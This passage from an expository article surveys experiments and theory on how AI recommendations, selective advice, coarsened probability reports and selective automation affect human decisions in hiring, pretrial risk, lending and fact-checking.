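| Complementary Triage | A, E | B, C | D | Follow advice except about engineers, and use the role well when they get none |

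The first two algorithms assume that people would decide at random if they got no recommendation, so they always give one.

The next table compares people's decisions with two benchmarks. The first is the share of decisions that would have been correct if people had followed every recommendation and otherwise decided like the group without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess call this share the triage effect, and they call the difference between it and the actual share the response effect. The response effect comes from people departing from the advice or deciding differently when they get none. The second benchmark is the performance of a perfect reasoner who sees the role and the recommendation.

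| Algorithm | If people followed all advice | Response effect, in points | Actual share correct | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | 76% | 0 | 76.2% | 84% |
| Complementary | 72% | +10 | 81.6% | 92% |
| Triage | 75% | +4 | 78.8% | 92% |
| Complementary Triage | 71% | +9 | 80.1% | 96% |

The Complementary algorithm gives less accurate advice than the Predictive one but led to more correct decisions, because participants tended to override it where it was wrong about engineers. With each of the last three algorithms, people did significantly better than either people or the best algorithm did alone. Doing better than both is uncommon, and happened in only 16 of the 53 articles in a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite.

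In theory, Complementary Triage should have come first, since a perfect reasoner who uses it makes only one mistake in 25. But it gives no recommendation for types B and C, and participants didn't use the applicant's role well on their own. Without advice, they hired about 60% of salespeople and 40% of communications applicants, roughly the shares that were good. Apart from engineers, types B and C contain four salespeople, all good, and two communications applicants, both bad. Following a "hire" recommendation for all six gives four correct decisions. Using the role perfectly gives six, but hiring at the participants' rates gives only 3.6 on average. A weak recommendation was therefore slightly better than none, although the 1.5-percentage-point difference between the two algorithms' results is small enough to be chance.

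Some people may also have found the more complicated algorithms hard to understand. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how it worked. This group did no better with the other three algorithms than with the Predictive one, while those who answered every question correctly did do better. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people answered these questions after they had been given an algorithm, so those who understood a complicated one may have been better at the task anyway.

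The game also made selective compliance unusually easy. Everyone knew that all engineers were good, so participants knew exactly when to overrule the software, and the designers knew which cases to leave to them. A real company doesn't know everything its managers know, and the managers may not be able to tell when their judgment is better than the software's.

### Learning from past mistakes

A company is more likely to have records of decisions that managers made before it bought the software. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to design recommendations from such records. For each type of applicant, the company checks how many of the applicants managers rejected were good, and how many of those they hired were bad. It then recommends the opposite of what managers did wherever that would have been right more often, and otherwise makes no recommendation.

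This rule gives the largest guaranteed improvement if monotonicity holds, if managers are at least as likely to follow advice that corrects a mistake as advice that creates one, and if having the software doesn't make their own decisions worse.

In the hiring game, all the type D applicants whom people refused without advice were good, so a "hire" recommendation can only help. For type E, the better recommendation depends on how people respond to advice. Out of every 100 decisions, people made 67 hires, 24 of them mistakes, and 33 refusals, 17 of them mistakes. A "hire" recommendation could correct those 17 mistaken refusals but spoil 16 correct ones. "Don't hire" could correct 24 mistaken hires but spoil 43 correct ones. If people are equally likely to follow helpful and harmful advice, "hire" is better. If they follow helpful advice more than about four times as often as harmful advice,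 "don't hire" is better.

This ratio determines the design. If it is 1, the method recommends "hire" for everyone except type A, for whom it gives no recommendation. The method produces the Predictive algorithm when the ratio is between about 1.3 and 4, and the Complementary algorithm when it is higher. The ratio can't be estimated from the records because the managers made these decisions without any advice to follow.

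Other experiments give some reason to doubt that the ratio is high. In the face-photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people revised most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly sure of. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio. Those whose first choice was less efficient than the recommended one changed it more than others did, but didn't end up significantly closer to the recommendation.

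The method also requires knowing how good the refused applicants were, which the game's designers knew but an employer usually doesn't. An employer can count its bad hires and so learn when to recommend "don't hire", but it needs further assumptions to learn when to recommend "hire".

### Learning from randomized advice

A company could test how people respond to recommendations instead of guessing. It would assign applicants at random to several rules, then adopt for each type of applicant the recommendation that led to the best results. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this method finds the best combination of the recommendations tried, provided that people respond to a message the same way regardless of which rule produced it.

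The hiring game suggests that how people respond to a recommendation depends on the rule that generates it. Applied to the game's data, the method chooses to recommend refusing type A and hiring types D and E, and to give no recommendation for B and C. This is the Triage algorithm, which led to 78.8% correct decisions, compared with 81.6% for the Complementary algorithm. If people's responses didn't depend on the rule, Triage should have done at least as well as every other algorithm in the experiment. The 2.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

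The meaning of a "hire" recommendation depends on the algorithm. Without advice, a communications applicant has a 40% chance of being good. After "hire", the chance is 50% under the Predictive algorithm, 33% under the Complementary one and 100% under the other two. Under the Complementary algorithm, "hire" therefore lowers the chance that a communications applicant is good, and "don't hire" raises it to 50%. Someone who understood this might defy the recommendation, which monotonicity rules out.

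People's responses to a message may be easier to predict when its meaning is fixed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's calibrated probability. They measured how often people were right at each probability and used this to predict the accuracy of five ways of reporting the AI's results or acting on them. When they tested all five, each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Every message in the experiment was a probability, and a calibrated 70% means the same thing under any rule. A company that prefers to give recommendations should test the finished rule again, because people may respond differently to the same recommendation when the rule behind it changes.

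### Deciding when to advise

Software can also ask for the person's own judgment first and use it to decide whether advice would help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 people each assess 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would violate the terms of their release before trial. A separate model, trained on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants, predicted whether an algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the participant's. Participants saw the algorithm's estimate only if the model predicted that it would be closer, and could then revise their own.

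Noti and Chen compared this policy with four others. The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, and the last column covers cases where the two estimates differed.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
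| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so people with selective advice nearly matched it. On a measure that uses the error instead of its square, they did slightly better than the algorithm. The last policy in the table is only a benchmark, because it requires knowing what each defendant later did.

Showing advice at random did worse than always showing it, so withholding advice helps only if the software picks the right cases. However, people responded more strongly to advice that came less often. Even in the random group, people who happened to see fewer of the algorithm's estimates were more likely to adopt them. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect.

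Selective advice also preserved a human strength that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, but people without advice did in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their other ones. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost never estimated zero, while those with selective advice did in 11% of cases.

The gain in accuracy came with a different mix of errors. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with selective advice rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they also rated 51% of the defendants who violated their terms as low risk, compared with 42% for people with constant advice. A court that worries mainly about violations might prefer constant advice.

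Noti and Chen's second model predicts whose estimate will be closer, but not whether the person will follow the advice. By McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, it should account for both. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes also counting the practical burden of advising people, along with the improvement in their decisions.

Some people may respond badly when software withholds advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. Half were told that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, but it actually withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated themselves knowledgeable about finance, those with the selective AI followed this advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those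 whose AI always gave advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% with the selective AI and 73% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 115 people counted as knowledgeable, and following the advice didn't always improve a decision. Each problem had two equally good answers, and if a participant had already chosen one of them, the AI recommended the other. The experiment therefore shows that a policy of withholding advice can change how people respond to later advice, but it provides much less evidence about whether their decisions improve.

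### Advice that changes how people work

Participants in the hiring game saw the applicant's role on the screen. Real managers have to read a file or conduct an interview, and may do this less carefully if they expect advice. Their own decisions would then be worse than before, contrary to what McLaughlin and Spiess assume.

This can happen even if people are rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. If a right answer earns them γ, a wrong one loses them β, and thinking costs them λ, they accept the AI's answer whenever

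P(AI is right) ≥ P(they are right) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right answer earns $1, a wrong one loses $1, and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing $0.20. Someone who would be right 85% of the time by working out the answer themselves will then accept any AI answer with at least a 75% chance of being right. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. In an experiment with 180 people, a bonus available only when the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved results. A smaller bonus on every question led some participants to pursue the bonus even when this made them less accurate.

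Better advice can reduce effort further. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each. Those with a better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with a worse one. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show in theory that an organization may choose to invest less in an AI's reliability so that its staff make an effort. In the fact-checking experiment, however, confident predictions also made people try less hard, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgment.

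People's responses also depend on how often they have seen advice before. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who follows a risk score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in every second case will find no effect, even if the judge would always follow the score once the court showed it in every case. Noti and Chen's scarcity effect is the opposite, since their participants responded more strongly to rarer advice. Either way, a trial that shows advice in only some cases can mislead a court that plans to show it in all of them.

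Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials dealt with such changes over time. They propose trials in which some people start using the software later than others and some stop early. Comparing new users with experienced ones shows the effect of habit, and comparing people who stopped with people who never started shows whether using the software has changed how well people decide without it.

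A company that wants to learn from randomized advice is safer assigning each manager a single rule than assigning rules applicant by applicant. If a manager's recommendations come from several rules, the manager can't know what "hire" means, and the company can't learn how that manager would respond to any one rule. McLaughlin and Spiess assigned one rule per manager in their experiment, although their theory allows rules to be assigned by applicant.

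## How much of a prediction to show

A recommendation such as "hire" is a very coarse report of a probability. Other reports, such as "above 50%" or a red, yellow or green light, fall between it and the exact number. By Blackwell's theorem, a reader who reasons correctly will decide at least as well with the exact number as with any coarser report, but many readers don't reason correctly. Two teams of economists have used information design to choose a report for real decision-makers and then tested it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) advise showing only whether the probability is above a well-chosen cut, in *Calibrated Coarsening*. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, advise letting the software decide alone when it is confident and showing people the exact probability in the other cases.

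### How a vaguer report can help

Lender A should lend when the probability of repayment is above 50%. Suppose A's loan officer sees the model's report and also reads each application, forming a good or bad impression of the applicant. Nobody in the 0.2 group makes a good impression, but a third of the 0.4 group, two thirds of the 0.6 group and everyone in the 0.8 group do. The impression depends only on facts the model has already used, so within a group, applicants who make a good impression repay no more often than those who make a bad one.

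The officer doesn't know this. Among all applicants, those who repay make a good impression twice as often as those who default, so the officer doubles the odds of repayment after a good impression and halves them after a bad one, whatever the model reports. The officer counts some evidence twice, like the doctor who reads the same scan as the model.

| Group | Impression | Officer's belief after the exact probability | Officer's belief after "above or below 50%" | Best decision |
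|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Bad | 11%, refuse | 18%, refuse | Refuse |
| 0.4 | Bad | 25%, refuse | 18%, refuse | Refuse |
| 0.4 | Good | 57%, lend | 46%, refuse | Refuse |
| 0.6 | Bad | 43%, refuse | 54%, lend | Lend |
| 0.6 | Good | 75%, lend | 82%, lend | Lend |
| 0.8 | Good | 89%, lend | 82%, lend | Lend |

The four groups have probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. An officer who sees the exact probabilities decides correctly for the lowest and highest groups but makes mistakes with the two in between. Showing only whether a probability is above or below 50% combines the two lower groups into one and the two higher groups into another. The label "above 50%" makes the 0.6 group look better than it is, by just enough to outweigh a bad impression. It also makes the 0.8 group look worse than it is, but not by enough to change the decision.

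The officer now makes the right decision about everyone, and 70% of decisions turn out well, compared with 67% when the officer sees the exact probability. An officer who saw no prediction would lend after every good impression, and 67% of decisions would also turn out well, so showing the exact probability doesn't change any decisions.

A cut in the wrong place doesn't help either. With a cut at 70%, "below 70%" implies an average probability of 40%. A good impression raises the officer's estimate to 57%, and the officer lends, as they would without the model. With a cut at 30%, an officer told "above 30%" still refuses after a bad impression, which is also what they would do without the model.

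Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that for an officer who departs from Bayes' rule, some two-value report would always do better than the exact number if the designer knew the officer's impression in each case. They assume little about the officer's mistake. A higher report must raise the officer's belief, and the belief after "above 50%" must be a weighted average of the beliefs that the exact numbers above 50% would have produced. In practice, the designer rarely knows the impression, so the same cutoff has to work for both good and bad impressions.

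### Where to put the cut

Moving the cut from 50% to 55% gives applicants between the two the lower report, so officers who follow the report now refuse them. Both reports also imply a higher probability than before. As a result, some officers who used to refuse applicants reported as "below" will lend to them, and some who used to refuse even applicants reported as "above" will lend to those.

When the designer doesn't know the impressions, Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best cut is close to the point where a perfect reasoner who knew only the prediction would be indifferent. That point is 50% for lender A and two thirds for lender B. The result requires that moving the cut slightly changes few people's willingness to follow the report, and that the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest.

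Both conditions seem reasonable for many jobs. Hardly anybody would treat "above 52%" differently from "above 50%", and people who overrule a report will usually have unusually strong impressions in either direction. The second condition can fail if officers overrule the software mainly to lend. They then follow it mostly when their impressions are poor, and if those impressions contain real information, the cut should be higher.

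This theorem finds the best two-value report, but it doesn't show that such a report beats the exact number when impressions vary. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows that merging reports into categories completely removes the harm from biased updating if the categories are safe and lossless. Safe means that the biased reader takes the right action after each category, and lossless means that the categories keep all the value the information has for a perfect reasoner. In the loan example, the categories "above 50%" and "below 50%" are both safe and lossless.

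Now suppose that lender A should give small loans to the 0.6 group and large ones to the 0.8 group. A lossless report has to distinguish these groups, but the officer would then go back to refusing some of the 0.6 group, so no report can be both lossless and safe. Braghieri also proves that biased updating is hardest to correct in the decisions where information would be most valuable to a perfect reasoner.

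### The loan-specialist experiment

In October and early November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong asked 149 loan specialists in the United States, who averaged 12 years' experience, to assess simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. Each specialist made ten practice decisions and then 50 more, ten in each of five conditions. Specialists earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the applicant had repaid on time or refusing one that the applicant hadn't.

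The researchers had trained a model on data from about 300,000 applicants. The specialists knew that it used all the facts they saw, such as income, time in the current job and credit scores. Their estimates added nothing to its predictions.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 68% |
| Exact probability | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
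| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Because both kinds of mistake were equally serious, the theory predicts a best cut near 50%. That cut did 4 percentage points better than the exact probability and 6 better than no prediction. The other two cuts did about as well as no prediction, as in the four-group example. Allowing for differences between the applications reduces the advantage over the exact probability to about 3 points, roughly two standard errors from zero, so the result is encouraging but not very precise.

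Specialists who always followed the 50% report would have been right 82% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong write in their introduction that the report closed 40% of the gap, but the averages in the table imply about a third. Specialists followed the report mainly when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom they would otherwise have refused.

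Specialists also worked faster with the 50% report, taking about 43 seconds per application, 7% less than with the exact probability. When the researchers later offered them a choice of reports, 69 chose the exact probability, while 45 chose a two-value report and 35 chose no AI at all.

Specialists differed greatly in how they used the reports. Men gained 9.5 points from the 50% report compared with no prediction, while women gained 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well without AI. This suggests choosing a cutoff for each specialist. A specialist who refuses many applicants even after seeing "above 50%" might accept the stronger recommendation in "above 70%".

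For each report, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated how good each specialist's own impression had to be for them to approve a loan. Each specialist made only ten decisions per condition, so the statistical model also used the behaviour of similar specialists. In a simulation with 1,000 further applications, 55% of the specialists did best with the 50% cut, 30% with the 70% cut and 15% with the 30% cut. Giving everyone their best cut raised predicted accuracy by another 2.5 points.

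This gain is a prediction, and errors in the estimates could easily assign people to the wrong cut. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment to test personal cuts. In the first stage, loan officers make decisions with several kinds of report, and the researchers use these decisions to set each officer's cut for the second stage.

The model alone was right 82% of the time, so a bank that could let it decide would not need any of these reports. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their method for organisations that must leave the final decision to a person. They point out that American lenders remain liable for discrimination in consumer loans, and that a decision made by opaque software is hard to defend in court.

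### Accuracy at each probability

Agarwal and colleagues also assume nothing about which mistakes people make. They base their predictions on V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly after seeing an AI's calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If people simply followed the AI, V(x) would equal max(x, 1 − x).

Applying V to reports other than exact probabilities requires assuming that people's accuracy after a report depends only on the probability it implies. Under this assumption, people are as accurate after a report that means "70%" as after one that means "either 50% or 90%, equally likely".

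When a person's own information is independent of the AI's, given the truth, the assumption holds if the person reasons perfectly. It also holds if they give either source too much or too little weight in the way that Grether's formula describes. It can fail when the person and the AI share information. For example, Lender A's officer is right 53% of the time when shown an exact probability of 0.4. The report "below 70%" also implies a probability of 0.4, but the officer is right 62% of the time when shown that report, because some of the applicants come from the 0.2 group, about whom the officer makes no mistakes.

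If the assumption holds, the designer can use the concave-envelope method, with accuracy as the reporter's payoff. Merging reports helps where the payoff curve rises above a straight line between two of its points. A convex curve never does this, so merging never helps when the curve is convex.

The accuracy of Lender A's officer has such a bulge. The officer is right 53% of the time when shown 0.6 and 80% of the time when shown 0.8, which averages to 67%. When shown only "above 50%", which implies 0.7, the officer is right 70% of the time.

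The designer should automate a decision wherever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x). A perfect reasoner could always do at least as well as the AI by copying it, so automating their decisions would never improve accuracy.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people in the United States each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. For each one, participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, and reported doing so for nearly two thirds of the statements. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

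Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. The table gives the estimated accuracy at three probabilities.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see this probability | Following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% right | 76% right |
| 57% | 64% right | 57% right |
| 81% | 79% right | 81% right |

At 24%, people would have been right more often if they had answered "false" every time. At 57%, the AI was little better than a coin toss, and people's own research made a real difference. Below about 33% and above about 69%, the AI did better than people; in between, people did better.

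The estimated curve was close to convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide in the outer ranges and show people the exact probability in all other cases. Agarwal and colleagues call this selective automation.

They also designed a three-colour report, with cutoffs at 40% and 68%. The screen showed the average probability for each range instead of a colour. These averages, 24%, 57% and 81% in the table, would correspond to red, yellow and green.

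In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The predictions below come from the July data. The last column averages people's time over all statements, including those the AI decided alone.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people see the exact probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
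| AI decides when confident; people see no individual predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see a three-colour report | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The three-colour report did as well as the exact probability, within the margin of error. Both helped considerably compared with no prediction. Selective automation was more accurate than either and used less than half as much human time.

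Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The curve is nearly flat in the middle, so showing an exact probability of 45% or 60% changes people's accuracy very little. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, so a firm that wanted a simple system could give its staff the hard cases without showing them the AI's predictions.

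Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate a statistical formula would be if it combined the AI's probability with the probability each person stated after seeing the AI's. It would be 75.3% accurate, hardly better than selective automation. A more complicated system, in which people gave their judgments and software made the final decision, would therefore have improved accuracy very little here.

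The method's predictions were good but not perfect. People who weren't shown the AI's predictions did better than expected, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. This breaks the method's assumption, but only slightly, since the correlation between people's judgments and the AI's was low, between 0.13 and 0.20 among statements with the same true answer. The method would face a much harder test in a field where people and software rely on the same evidence.

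Many systems that divide cases between people and software assume that people's accuracy on a case stays the same whatever the system tells them. A cruder method based on this assumption would have done worse. On statements in the lowest range, people without predictions were right 61% of the time, so the expected accuracy with the three-colour report would also have been 61%. People who saw the report were actually right 73% of the time, because they learned something from it.

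### Too much trust in themselves

People who ignore a good prediction may distrust the AI or trust themselves too much. The fact-checkers were overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false.

To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined their own information with the AI's probability, then calculated how much accuracy would improve if each mistake were corrected on its own. People would have gained only 0.1 points by weighting the AI's probability correctly, but 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, by weighting their own information correctly.

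The radiology experiment found the reverse. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because there is just one experiment of each kind. But the difference matters for training, because a course that taught the fact-checkers to trust AI more would have missed the main problem.

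Another possible remedy is to exaggerate the predictions, as Xu and Dean's software does for its loan manager. Agarwal and colleagues worked out what a designer would do if they assumed that people's responses never changed. The software would show 100% whenever the true probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. The designer would expect 74.7% accuracy. But once people had learned what "100%" meant, the exaggeration would only hide information, and accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for exact probabilities. Coarsening avoids this problem because the report stays true.

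The AI's predictions also reduced people's effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Across all statements, showing predictions reduced three measures of effort by about a tenth. The quality of people's own information fell slightly, mostly on statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, where that information pointed to the right answer about 3 percentage points less often. If the drop in effort had hurt people's judgment more, it could have made the curve bulge, and hiding some of the detail would then have been better.

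### A stronger model

Because V describes people's responses and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate without another experiment how a better model would change the best policy. They kept the 2024 curve and used predictions that GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, made for 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
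| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under that policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who made the final decision did slightly better than the AI alone, but with the newer model they would do 3.4 points worse than the AI alone. The best policy would still leave about one statement in seven to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a point over full automation. Most of the statements left to people have probabilities close to 33% or 69%, where the choice between a person and the AI makes little difference.

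A firm would probably not pay people to check 14% of its statements for so small a gain. It might still want the checks for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as detecting a sudden fall in the AI's accuracy.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to "90%" from the new model as they did to "90%" from the old one. If they knew the new model was better, they might trust it more and so lose less by making the final decision themselves. The new model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because when the researchers checked 20 of the statements on which it disagreed with the official answer, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12.

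### What simple categories cost

Both teams considered reports that divide the scale into a few intervals. This restricts both the number of reports and their shape. In the fact-checking experiment, limiting the number to three was predicted to reduce performance by 0.3 percentage points compared with showing the exact probability, but there was no measurable loss in practice.

The restriction on shape rules out reports that combine separate parts of the scale, like the grade a school gave to both its best and worst students. Chen and colleagues guarantee at least half of the best payoff under this restriction. They note that the restriction does not lower the best achievable payoff when the payoff curve is convex, concave, or convex up to some point and concave after it. The fact-checking curve is nearly convex, so there is little reason to look for anything more complicated than intervals.

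The restriction to intervals can hurt the reporter when the reporter needs to produce particular beliefs. In one of their examples, all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the reporter gains 1 if the reader's average belief is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and 0 otherwise. The reporter can always succeed by giving one label to every state between 1/12 and 7/12, which average 1/3, and another to all other states, which average 2/3. With intervals, the reporter can succeed at most two thirds of the time, for example by giving one label to all states up to 2/3, which average 1/3, and another to the rest, which average 5/6.

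The guarantee is weaker when the reader cares about several quantities. A bank, for example, may need to know both an applicant's chance of repaying and the likely profit. The natural counterpart of an interval is then a region without dents or holes. Chen and colleagues prove that with m quantities, the best rule of this kind achieves at least 1/(m + 1) of the best payoff, which is one third for two quantities.

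These are worst cases, so we can't infer much about a typical system from them. If the payoff is accuracy and the best possible rule achieves 75%, a guarantee of half that payoff allows accuracy as low as 37.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A designer who has measured V can do much better by calculating the actual loss. Finding the best intervals is computationally hard in general, but not for a short report on a percentage scale. With three categories and cuts at whole percentages, there are only 4,851 possibilities, and a computer can try them all.

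### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference between the two settings is whether people had information that the model lacked. The loan specialists saw only facts that the model had, while the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't. In the four-group example, suppose that lender A's officer interviews applicants instead of reading the file that the model uses, and that the officer's impression is right for two thirds of the repayers and two thirds of the defaulters in every group. The officer still doubles or halves the odds, but this is now the correct response.

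| Officer's impression | No prediction | "Above or below 50%" | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | 67% right | 70% right | 67% right |
| Adds independent information | 67% right | 70% right | 73% right |

The officer behaves the same way in both rows. When told only whether the prediction is above or below 50%, the officer always follows the report, which is an improvement in the first row but wastes good information in the second. In Braghieri's terms, the categories are no longer lossless.

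Real loan officers may be in either position. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025) examines a small-business lender whose officers make decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's contribution, when decisions used more soft information, meaning information that is hard to put into numbers. They added less when they had conflicting interests or were under mental strain. Dreyfuss and Hoong's result may therefore not apply to a bank whose officers visit the businesses they lend to.

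Another difference is that Dreyfuss and Hoong ruled out automation, while Agarwal and colleagues allowed it and found that it was best for the cases on which people most often ignored a confident prediction. A coarser report might also have helped in those cases, but once the software decides them, there is much less for coarsening to correct.

The best report also depends on the designer's goal. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best one for a designer who only wants people to agree with the AI. It has just two values, with a cut between 52% and 53%, close to the cut that worked best for the loan specialists. Agreement is the right goal only when people can add nothing to the prediction, as in the loan experiment. Showing the exact number is best for a designer who wants the probabilities people state to be as close to the truth as possible.

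Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. Among the loan specialists, the 50% report had an advantage of 4 points over the exact probability (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7). Among the fact-checkers, the three-colour report's advantage was 0.2 points (about −1 to 1). The intervals barely overlap, and the reports also differed. The 50% report had two values, while the three-colour report had three and also gave an average probability.

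A bank can test which row of the table describes its own staff. It would ask officers for their estimate before showing them the prediction, then compare applicants with the same predicted probability. If the applicants the officers rated higher repay no more often than the others, the officers are adding nothing, and the bank should consider a coarse report or automation. If they repay more often, a coarse report could lose useful knowledge. The bank can observe repayment only for people who received loans, so it would need to approve some applicants its officers would have refused.
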